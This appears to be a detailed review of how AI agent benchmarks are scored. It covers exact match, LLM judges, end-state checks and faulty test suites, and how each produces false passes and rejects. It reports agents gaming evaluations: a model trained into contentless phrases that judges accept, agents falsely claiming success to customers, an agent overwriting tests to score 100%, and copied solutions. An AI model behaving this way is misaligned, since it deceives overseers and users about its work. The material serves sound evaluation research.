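Exact match also gives a near miss the same zero as a large error. Abbood, Meng and Collier (2025), in *Time to Revisit Exact Match*, studied this with TempAnswerQA, a set of 3,434 questions whose answers are all dates or durations. They drew the questions from two earlier benchmarks, TempTabQA (about Wikipedia tables) and Test of Time (synthetic).

Exact match ignores the size and subject of a mistake, as an example with two models and two questions shows. The first question is how many hours before a certain anaesthetic a patient should stop taking a drug, and the second is how many hours apart two time zones are. The answers in the key are 8 and 3. Model A answers 8 and 5, and model B answers 24 and 3. Both score 50% on exact match, although B's mistake is much larger and concerns medication.

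Abbood and colleagues therefore also measured the size of the errors. Their simpler measure is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE), which for n answers y with keys k is

sMAPE = (100% / n) × Σ |y − k| / (|y| + |k|).

Among six language models tested, Llama-3.3-70B had the best exact-match score, but Qwen2.5-14B had the lowest symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE), which measures how far numerical answers are from the key. One of Llama's answers gave a spacecraft's travel time to Mars as 0.057 days, when the key was 418.

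A percentage is less informative for calendar years, because an error of a century is under 3%. To address this, another measure divides each error by the typical spread of answers of the same kind. Llama-3.1-8B came last on exact match but second on this measure. The choice of measure therefore affects how models rank, and Abbood and colleagues say more work should verify the benefits of the alternatives.

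The most common error was to miss by exactly one unit, which accounted for 49.5% of the errors on TempTabQA and 11.6% on Test of Time. Some of these answers are false rejects. If a source gives only a person's year of birth, the person could be either of two ages in any later year, but the key contains only one. Others are real mistakes. Trick questions, which confuse models about whether to count the first and last day, made up 7% of Test of Time but 22% of its off-by-one errors. At most 49.5% of the errors on TempTabQA are therefore false rejects of this kind, and accepting answers within one unit of the key would also accept real mistakes.

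### Wrong answers that pass

Zhu and colleagues audited WebArena and found that it overestimated agents' performance by 1.4–5.2%. One cause was the substring rule, which ignored extra content, so an agent could pass by listing everything on a page. Another was the language-model judge, which passed empty replies on "N/A" tasks that a literal comparison would have rejected. The judge also accepted an answer that gave the two stages of a journey as 45 and 8 minutes, which add up to 53, when the journey should take 63. The range covers both causes without separating them.

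More sophisticated rules can introduce new false accepts. In *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, the third scorer accepted x² − 2x + 1 for a key of (x − 1)². The two expressions are equal, but if a problem asks for the factors of x² − 2x + 1, an agent could pass by repeating the expression without factoring it. Math-Verify's developers anticipated a similar problem with inequalities. Their matcher rejects the inequality 1 < x < 2 when the key is an interval such as (1, 2), because a model could otherwise copy the inequality from the question without solving it.

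WebArena thus has errors in both directions, and a looser rule reduces one kind by adding to the other. Suppose an agent is right on a share t of the tasks. A looser rule accepts a further share u of its right answers, such as paraphrases, and a further share v of its wrong answers, such as lists and denials. The change corrects more verdicts than it spoils only if

t × u > (1 − t) × v.

A looser matching rule can improve the scoring of strong agents and worsen the scoring of weak ones. Suppose the rule accepts another 10% of right answers and another 5% of wrong ones. For an agent that is right on 80% of tasks, it corrects the verdict on 8% of tasks and introduces an error on 1%. For an agent that is right on 20%, it corrects 2% and introduces errors on 4%. Loose matching is therefore riskiest on hard benchmarks, where most answers are wrong.

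### Defences and their costs

A benchmark can keep a strict matcher and prevent false rejects by stating the format it requires. The full instructions on GAIA's leaderboard, for example, rule out commas and units in numbers, and articles and abbreviations in text. The leaderboard's maintainers report that GPT-4-level models follow these rules easily. However, the score then partly measures how well a model follows the format, and a model trained on another convention may lose passes for reasons unrelated to the task.

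Requiring a single answer stops agents from passing by listing several answers or hedging. GAIA's scorer enforces this automatically, because it compares the whole answer and "1986 or 1987" is not a number. But a matcher that extracts the last number in the output would take 1987 from the same phrase and mark it correct if the key is 1987. The single-answer requirement also means that an agent that accurately reports that its sources disagree between 1986 and 1987 gets the same zero as one that is wrong.

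Negation is harder for a substring matcher to handle. A simple rule rejects any output that contains "not", but it would also reject "The wing did not open until 1987", which is correct. A more careful rule has to work out which words the negation applies to, which takes more than simple text matching. Developers who need to accept freely worded answers usually use a language model as judge.

*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes WebArena-Verified, a revision of WebArena with audited tasks and answer keys and with deterministic evaluators, which return the same verdict every time. Some of these evaluators check the browser's network traffic, but not every agent produces the record they need. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) therefore kept some of WebArena's older checks and gave an agent credit if any applicable evaluator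 accepted its work. This allows different agent designs to be compared, but each additional evaluator is another chance to accept incorrect work.

People can also review the verdicts. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers examined every failed run and changed the verdict only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the task's requirements. They did not accept claims that rested only on the agent's own memory, and they kept both the original and the corrected scores. This takes a lot of work, and because reviewers overturned only fails, the corrections can only raise the score, which still counts runs that were wrongly passed.

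A benchmark has to apply the same scoring rule to every result it compares. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* also tested Qwen3-8B after training that made its answers shorter. Under the strictest scorer, the model's score rose from 18.55% to 84.97%, largely because the trained model wrote its answers in a plainer format. Under Math-Verify, the score fell from 96.35% to 93.00%, but a second extraction pass that looked for answers after "Answer:" restored 3.23 points, nearly all of the apparent loss.

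## Matching answers with a language-model judge

A language model can match "nineteen eighty-seven" to 1987, and can accept "The wing did not open until 1987" as giving that year despite the "not". A benchmark that uses a language model as its matcher, called a model judge, therefore avoids many of the false rejects that text rules produce. But an agent's choice of words can now affect the verdict.

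For each task, the benchmark's software puts the question, the key and the agent's response into a prompt, sends the prompt to the judge and reads a label from the reply. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, write this as a function:

J(question, key, response) → yes or no

Some evaluations give the judge no answer key, so it has to decide for itself whether the response is right. Researchers use "LLM-as-a-judge" for grading both with and without a key, although the two differ greatly in reliability.

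### SimpleQA's three labels

SimpleQA's judge is a ChatGPT model that gives each answer one of three labels. Wei and colleagues illustrate the labels with a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer in the key is Wout Weghorst.

| Label | Condition | Example response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the whole key and doesn't contradict it | Weghorst, with the minutes of his goals |
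| Incorrect | Contradicts the key in any way, even with a hedge | Weghorst and Virgil van Dijk |
| Not attempted | Lacks the whole key but doesn't contradict it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

The third label separates an agent that abstains from one that gives a wrong answer.

The prompt instructs the judge to ignore capitalization, punctuation, grammar and the order of items. Answers may also misspell names or leave out details that are obvious from the question, such as "San Francisco" for a key of "San Francisco, California". An agent may hedge or guess as long as the response contains the whole key and nothing that contradicts it, so under these instructions its tone should not affect the grade.

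Numbers must agree with the key to the key's last significant figure. For a key of 120k, the judge should accept 115k and 124k but reject 113k. One of the prompt's examples, meant to show that an agent may leave out the unit, breaks this rule by accepting "1.75" for a height of 1.73 metres. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), which tests models that search the web, reuses the prompt, including this example. A judge that followed the example would be more lenient than the rule allows.

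False claims that accompany the right answer are harder to detect. Under the prompt, a correct response must contain no incorrect information, but the judge is given only the question and the key to check it against. Suppose an agent answers the question about the museum wing with "1987, according to the museum's annual report", but no such report exists. The citation doesn't contradict the key, so the judge can flag it only if it happens to recognize that the report is made up.

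Later prompts differ on this point. *Cortex* (2026) uses a shorter version that marks a response incorrect if it "adds a false claim", but gives the judge no further evidence for finding one. Its judge also receives an extracted answer, which may no longer include the citation. The prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead tells the judge to ignore any explanation and accept an answer that "matches, implies or covers" the key. A judge could therefore read "between 1985 and 1990" as covering 1987.

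### Reports with the answer somewhere inside

Agents that write long research reports often place the answer in the middle of a paragraph, so their developers use more lenient judge prompts. *Video-DeepResearch* (Fang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about videos by identifying objects in the frames and searching the web for them. The judge checks whether the agent's report contains the correct answer "anywhere in its content", including in a table. Under the prompt, the judge should check that the report is consistent with the answer, but the stated criterion for a "yes" is only that the report contains it.

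The table below shows the grades that invented responses about the museum wing should get under this prompt and SimpleQA's. A real judge may not follow the instructions exactly.

| Response | SimpleQA's prompt | Video-DeepResearch's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Probably 1987, but I am not sure | Correct | Yes |
| 1987, with an invented source | Correct, unless the judge knows the source is false | Yes |
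| 1987, with the wrong architect, cost and donor | Correct, unless the judge spots an error | Yes |
| 1987 in a table, 1986 in the conclusion | Incorrect | Unclear |
| I could not find the year | Not attempted | No |

The report in the third row would mislead a reader on three points and still pass. The verdict in the fourth row depends on how much weight the judge gives the consistency check. A reader who read only the conclusion would get the wrong year.

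Fang and colleagues also used the same judge, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, to reward their agents during training. This training stage raised one agent's average score from 56.8% to 59.3%. If the judge wrongly accepts some kind of response, an agent that learned to produce it would have been rewarded in training and would also pass in the test. Part of the 2.5-point gain could therefore come from wrong answers that the judge accepts. Rescoring the same answers with a different judge, or having people read a sample, would help show whether it does.

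### Agreement with people

Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark developers to give evidence of a judge's accuracy, self-consistency and agreement with people. In an informal check of SimpleQA's judge, Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 for each label, and disagreed with the judge on two.

Their check of a third annotator's answers also gives a rough false-reject rate. The judge wrongly rejected 15 answers. If all 944 answers it passed were right, it rejected 15 of 959 matching answers, or 1.6%. The check gives no false-accept rate because nobody re-read the answers the judge passed.

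Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, make the strongest case for language-model judges that have the answer key. They wanted an alternative to multiple choice because the options can give the answer away. A small model trained on other questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option benchmark, picked the right option 41% of the time without seeing the question, against 10% by chance. Without options, the model under test has to produce its own answer, and a grader has to decide whether that answer matches the key even if the wording differs.

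They measured agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for chance:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The results for one model's answers to difficult problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, were:

| Scoring method | π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, with the key | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as judge, with the key | 0.97 |
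| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the key | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |

A 1.7-billion-parameter judge with the key agreed with the reference verdicts far better than a 671-billion-parameter model without it. Those verdicts came from Math-Verify, the rule-based matcher, so this comparison does not measure agreement with people. To measure that, Chandak and colleagues graded answers by hand on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Recent models with a key agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other, while judges without a key agreed poorly. The choice of method also changed several models' rankings.

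An answer key makes the judge's task easier. The judge only has to determine whether two answers mean the same thing in the context of the question. Without a key, it must determine whether the response is one of the possible correct answers, which may require solving the task. If the key is 7√3 and the agent writes √147, a judge that could not solve the original problem can still confirm with a line of algebra that the two are equal.

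The advantage disappears when a task has many different correct answers. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for a graph (a set of points joined by lines) that contains a cycle. A program can easily check any graph for a cycle. Comparing the agent's graph with a stored one is harder and would reject every other valid graph. A key is most useful when a task has only one right answer that can be written in many ways.

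Zhao and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's verdicts agreed closely with human judgments, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 on 500 answers from five benchmarks. Kappa also corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is again perfect agreement. On VerifyBench, a set of answers with human-checked verdicts, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time and Math-Verify 67%. Both studies compared judges with people on ordinary answers from language models, so their results don't show how a judge treats unusual ones.

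### Answers with no content

Zhao and colleagues discovered such a case when a training run failed. They were training a model with rewards from a judge that had the answer key, and the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only stock phrases that introduce a solution, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them.

They then gave a range of judges ten responses that contained no answer, so every pass was a false accept. Some responses were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and the others were short openings, such as a heading for a solution, in several languages. The tasks came from five benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning, and every judge had the answer key.

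| Judge | Average false-accept rate | Highest rate for one response on one benchmark | Kappa with people on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Retrained 7B judge | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 12.4% and o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, averaged 6.0%. A high agreement score doesn't rule out this weakness. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people on ordinary answers but accepted two thirds of the responses that contained no answer.

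Zhao and colleagues tried several remedies. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false-accept rate from 87.6% to 0% on a set of school arithmetic problems and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. This remedy has limited use because many answers outside mathematics make no sense without the question. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts was unreliable, as it lowered the larger Qwen model's average to 50.9% but raised the smaller one's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

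Retraining the judge worked best. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it a fail. They added these examples to 160,000 ordinary verdicts and trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on the whole set. The last row of the table shows the results. None of the ten test responses appeared among the new examples. The retrained judge may still have other weaknesses, and Zhao and colleagues suggest testing phrases that usually come at the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the work.

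Agents seldom submit a punctuation mark as an answer, so these rates do not estimate how much a typical pass rate is inflated. They matter most when developers train an agent against a judge, because the agent can learn to give any response that the judge rewards. Agents also give empty replies without such training, and WebArena's judge accepted some of them. A developer can easily test for the problem by submitting blank and irrelevant responses to every task and checking that the pass rate is zero.

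### Confident claims of success

A judge without an answer key may have little evidence except the agent's own account of its work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied runs in which an agent claimed to have completed a task but had not. An agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database has no record of one.

The main data were 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench that also scores runs by their end state. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 (36%) ended with a false claim of success, 753 ended with an honest admission or a handover to a person, and the rest were ambiguous. Advani sorted the closing messages by text patterns, and a manual check of 200 messages confirmed 91.5% of their labels.

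Five judges then read a sample of 295 runs, reported whether the agent had completed the task, and gave a confidence level. In most conditions they had no key. In one condition, three of the judges also received the task's specification, which includes the expected actions and is the closest equivalent to a key in this study.

Advani measured the results by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each run had a suspicion score based on the judge's verdict and confidence. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success has a higher score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. Suppose two false successes score 0.3 and 0.1, and two true successes score 0.2 and 0.05. The false success has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and the AUROC is 1 when every false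 success scores higher than every true success.

The highest AUROC from any combination of judge and prompt was 0.640, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the full specification, the same judge reached 0.632. Advani concludes that judges fail to use the information they have. However, Advani added the specification to the basic prompt, which kept the closing message and gave this judge an AUROC of 0.576. Compared with that prompt, the specification helped somewhat, though the result was still poor. GPT-4o improved from 0.488 to 0.529, and Llama 3.3-70B did not improve.

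Confident wording was at least part of the cause. When Advani compared false claims of success with honest failures, three judges rated the honest failures as more likely to have failed, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. All of these runs had failed, so an accurate judge would have rated both groups alike. In a small experiment that tested wording more directly, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of honest failures to claim success confidently, while the record of the agent's actions stayed the same. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs (24%).

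In a second test, on the benchmark AppWorld, the agents wrote no closing message and the best judge reached an AUROC of only 0.54. This low score is weak evidence that the judge was poor, because the test set contained 100 false successes, 100 honest failures and no successful runs. A perfect judge would have marked all 200 runs as failures, and its AUROC would have been 0.5.

On τ²-bench, a simple classifier trained on the text of earlier runs did much better than the judges, with an AUROC of 0.83 on unseen tasks. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of the flagged runs were false alarms. The AUROC also fell below 0.70 when Advani trained the classifier on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. Advani recommends using the classifier to choose runs for human review, and checking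 the environment directly when the stakes are high.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) cite these results as a reason to limit what model judges may decide. In their system for auditing benchmark scores, models only label pieces of evidence, and a label that affects a verdict needs a majority of three votes. Fixed rules then produce the verdict. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that voting alone offers limited protection, because a model can make the same mistake in repeated verdicts.

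The low AUROC of Advani's judges is a reason for caution about evaluations that replace the key with a judge's reading of the agent's report. It doesn't estimate how often a judge with a key would accept a wrong short answer, because Advani's judges had a much harder task than SimpleQA's. They had to determine from a long record whether a series of actions had succeeded.

### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's mistakes

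If a benchmark's developers know how often their judge is wrong, they can correct the pass rate. Let p be the share of outputs that are right, a the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, and b the share of right outputs that it rejects. Passes come from two groups. The right outputs contribute p(1 − b), and the wrong ones contribute (1 − p)a. The observed pass rate q is their sum:

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

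Collecting the terms in p gives

q = a + p(1 − a − b)

and therefore

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b).

Suppose the judge passes 70% of an agent's outputs, accepting 20% of the wrong ones and rejecting 2% of the right ones. Then the share of outputs that are right is p = (0.70 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.02) = 0.50 / 0.78, or about 64%, six points below the agent's score.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper. In practice a and b are unknown, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people have also graded, and adds a confidence interval for the corrected rate.

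That interval can be wide. Suppose the calibration set contains 50 wrong outputs and the judge accepted 10 of them. The estimate of a is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 31%. As a rises across that range, the corrected rate in the example falls from 69% to 58%, even if q and b are exact. The problem is worse with a capable agent, because people may have to grade hundreds of its outputs to find 50 wrong ones.

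*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula also requires a judge that is better than random guessing, which in this notation means a + b must be less than 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. An error of one point in q changes the corrected rate by 1.3 points when the denominator is 0.78, and by five points when it is 0.2.

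The correction does not help when a judge finds no mistakes. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored agents handling customers' transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of fault present, and in one batch it reported none. For that batch, q = 1 in the formula. If the judge never rejects a right output, then b = 0 and p = (1 − a) / (1 − a) = 1, whatever the value of a. The corrected score is perfect even when the judge misses most faults, so someone has to examine the outputs independently.

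### Why each agent needs its own correction

Human grading is expensive, and measuring a and b once for every agent on a leaderboard reduces the amount needed. This assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on every agent's outputs, but the rate may differ between agents. In Advani's results, the share of failed runs that ended in a false claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. If the judge is more likely to accept answers that confidently claim success, it will accept a larger share of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's failures.

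Take two agents that are both right on 60% of tasks, and a judge that rejects 2% of right outputs from either. It accepts 5% of the first agent's wrong outputs but 20% of the second's, because the second writes more persuasively. Their observed pass rates are

0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.608

0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.668.

The more persuasive agent scores six points higher but is not right more often. Suppose the developers pool the two agents' outputs, estimate a single false-accept rate of 12.5%, and use it to correct both scores.

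| Agent | True rate | Observed rate | After the shared correction | After its own correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 60.8% | 56.5% | 60% |
| Persuasive | 60% | 66.8% | 63.5% | 60% |

The shared correction subtracts the same number from both scores and then divides both by 0.855, which widens the gap from 6 points to 7. For the same reason, a shared correction can never change a ranking. If the plain agent were right on 62% of tasks, it would score about 62.7% and still rank below the persuasive one, both before and after the correction.

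The same assumption can fail when the material changes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On a calibration set, the judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used these rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs. The calibration set contained no pairs in which people had written both reviews. The researchers say it is plausible but untested that the judge had the same error rates on such pairs.

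*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also describes a method that can use graded outputs from the agent being scored. In its simplest form, the method takes the share of right outputs in the graded sample, adds the judge's pass rate on the full test, and subtracts the judge's pass rate on the sample. Suppose people find that 62% of a sample is right, while the judge passes 69% of the sample and 70% of the full test. The estimate is 62 + (70 − 69) = 63%. The judge's leniency towards this agent affects both pass rates, so the subtraction largely cancels it out. However, people must grade a new sample for every agent on the leaderboard.

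## Matching the end state of an agent's task

If an agent's task is to change something, such as a booking or a file, a benchmark can avoid most of the difficulty of judging the agent's wording. A program compares the end state with the answer key or, if the agent wrote software, runs tests on its code.

### Building and comparing an end state

In τ-bench, the agent talks to a customer played by a language model and uses functions to look up and change records in a shop's or an airline's database. It also receives a policy document with rules on refunds, exchanges and cancellations. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

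*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or only the exchange is possible, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The answer key contains one database change, the return of the bottle, and two strings that the agent's messages must include, "54.04" and "41.64".

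When the conversation ends, the program resets the database, carries out the key's actions on it and compares the result with the database that the agent left. It also searches the agent's messages for the required texts. The score is

r = r_action × r_output,

where r_action is 1 if the two databases are identical, r_output is 1 if the messages contain every required text, and each is otherwise 0. The agent can look up records in any order and phrase its messages however it likes.

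This method needs a task with only one correct end state. If the customer's instructions don't name a payment method, for example, the simulated customer may choose a different one in each run, and an agent that does everything right can fail. Yao and colleagues therefore tried each task with a GPT-4 agent and rewrote the instructions until they found no ambiguity. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked all those the agent rarely or never passed.

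The main benefit is that an agent gains nothing by falsely claiming success, whereas such claims misled the model judges in Advani's experiments. In *𝜏³-Bench*, which announces a later version of the benchmark, its developer Sierra likewise says that success on the new banking tasks depends on the database updates, not on how convincing the conversation sounds.

### What the comparison misses

The program checks little of what the agent tells the customer. In the water-bottle task, it checks only that both amounts occur somewhere in the messages. An agent that returned the bottle but swapped the two savings in its messages would pass, and so would one that made a false promise about when the money would arrive. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient for success, because an agent could return an item without first getting the confirmation the policy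 requires.

An end-state check can also miss damage. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena and OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer, check only the parts of the end state relevant to the task. If the task is to rename one file, an agent could rename it, delete another and still pass. τ-bench compares the whole database, so an agent that returned the bottle and also cancelled an unrelated order would fail. But even this comparison misses harm that doesn't change the database, such as telling one customer another's address.

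Some benchmarks check for a sign of success because success itself is hard to observe. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in websites. In one type of attack, the agent makes the database pause when a condition is true and learns about its contents from the delay. The benchmark checked the database's log for the pause command, but the command could be logged without being executed. Zhu and colleagues found that this check inflated agents' measured performance by 32.5%.

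### The checklist study

Zhu and colleagues found the fault in CVE-Bench while testing their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. They based the checklist on their own experience, earlier reports of faults, and the practices of 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI developers used or that had won awards at academic conferences.

They then assessed ten of the benchmarks, all with public code, chosen to cover every type of ability in the collection. A benchmark got one point for each item it satisfied and zero otherwise. Where they found a problem, they designed an experiment to measure its effect.

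Seven benchmarks had faults in outcome validity, seven had faults in task validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. These counts are a poor measure of how serious the faults were, because a benchmark was counted if it missed a single item. MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, is among the seven with faults in task validity only because its prompt did not specify the versions of tools such as Python. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, is also among them, and an agent could overwrite its tests and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. τ-bench is not among these seven, because the item-by-item assessment counts its impossible tasks only against outcome validity.

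The measured faults raised some scores and lowered others. In KernelBench, agents write fast code for graphics chips, and the benchmark tests it on random inputs. These inputs varied in value but not in shape or memory layout, so the benchmark overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. In OSWorld, 13 of 46 browser tasks no longer worked because the websites had changed, which lowered one leading agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points.

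### An agent that does nothing

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passed all of τ-bench's deliberately impossible tasks, because the answer keys for these tasks contain no database changes and no required text. These tasks make up 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks.

Yao and colleagues' GPT-4o agent passed only about 35% of the airline tasks, so it must have failed some of the tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, presumably because it made changes it should have refused to make.

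Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that prints the entire database. It passes the few tasks that require text already in the database, which make up 2% of the airline set and 3.6% of the retail set. It also passes the impossible tasks, because printing the database doesn't change it. It scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks. The 40% includes the 38% from the impossible tasks, so printing the database gained only one more airline task.

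Repeating the tasks does not expose either agent. Yao and colleagues introduced the metric that requires an agent to pass every trial, which they call pass^k for k trials. If an agent passed c of n trials, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An agent that passed six of eight trials has an estimated chance of 15/28, or 54%, of passing two in a row. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o fell from about 61% for one trial to less than 25% for eight. The do-nothing agent behaves identically every time, so it keeps its 38% on the airline tasks for any k.

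This does not mean that every agent's airline score is 38 points too high. An agent that checks the ticket, explains the rule and refuses has earned its pass. The problem is that a single pass rate combines tasks that require a change with tasks that require none. Here are two invented agents:

| Agent | Passes on 19 tasks with no change | Passes on 31 tasks with a change | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
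| Does nothing | 19 | 0 | 38% |
| Attempts every request | 8 | 11 | 38% |

A leaderboard could distinguish them by reporting the two columns separately, without any change to the keys. To also distinguish a careful refusal from an empty reply, the benchmark would have to check what the agent looked up or what it told the customer.

### Later versions of τ-bench

Later reviewers found many faulty keys besides the trivial ones. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL)'s *Benchmark* page for the original airline set lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known faults in their grading or specification. HAL's *Benchmark* page for a cleaned set of the other 26 describes the faults. Some keys contained the wrong passenger details, and some required the agent to cancel flights against the policy. Other requests were impossible because they involved dates that had already passed.

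*SABER* (2025), which adds checks before an agent changes a database, used a corrected version of the benchmark, τ-Bench Verified, and reports that GPT-5 and Claude 4 had further room to improve once the flaws were removed. Sierra's τ³-Bench includes corrections from an Amazon audit, Anthropic and other contributors. These replaced incorrect expected actions, removed ambiguities and tightened the scoring criteria. By EvalScope's count, there were more than 75 task fixes across the airline, retail and banking tasks. Sierra's announcement does not give a do-nothing agent's score on the corrected tasks, so it is unclear how much of the original problem remains.

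Corrections also make older scores hard to compare with newer ones. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, rescored 800 saved airline runs under the software release that contains these fixes. The release substantially changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Rescoring changed 77 of the 800 verdicts, some from fail to pass and others from pass to fail. Models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

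### Faults in test suites

A test suite accepts any code that passes, so it can accept incorrect code if the tests check too little. It can also reject correct code if the tests require something that the task description doesn't.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) is mainly about false rejects. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the audited problems had serious faults. The largest group, 35.5% of those audited, had tests that required a particular implementation. In one, the tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name would fail. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left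 out. For example, one description explained a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests also checked fixes for two others.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which a model often failed. It corresponds to about 82 faulty problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI gives a lower estimate, with roughly 5% to 10% of problems invalid, and notes that the figure depends on how strict the assessment is.

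Auditing problems that models fail is a poor way to find tests that accept wrong code. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents passed about 5% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks without a correct repair. One task concerned a charting library that could not fit a curve when values were missing. Its test removed both the x and y values from the same rows. A faulty repair dropped missing values from each column separately and reported an error if the columns then had different lengths. This repair passed the test but would fail for a user whose data lacked only a y value.

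After its audit, OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter selected 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Five software engineers also reviewed each task, and their reviews identified 249 (34.1%).

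Most of these faults were again likely to cause false rejects. In an example from The Decoder, the task description specified one space but the hidden test required two. Tests that let incomplete work pass were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the first review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers.

The best models nevertheless passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model with that score must have passed some broken tasks. Some of these have tests that accept incomplete work, but a model that passed all of those and every sound task would score only 76.7%. The best models may have passed other broken tasks by guessing an unstated requirement or by copying the original solution, which The Decoder reports some models did.

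Passing tests is also weak evidence of qualities that the tests do not cover. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies 170 confirmed cases of security weaknesses that tests had missed in agents' work. In some cases the agent left out a protection or implemented it inadequately, and in others it introduced a new weakness.

Repairing a test suite can change scores considerably. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected 28 of its 89 command-line tasks. Most of the agents its developers compared scored higher on the new version, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 12.1% higher.

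### Runs that the grader skipped

A benchmark with sound keys and tests can still produce a misleading pass rate if its grader does not run. HAL tested the same models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two agent programs, the benchmark-specific Tool-Calling and the general-purpose Generalist. Liu compared their results for nine models on the 41 tasks whose reference solution looks up or changes something in the database. The Generalist passed 30%, 13 percentage points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader could easily have concluded that a general-purpose agent is less accurate.

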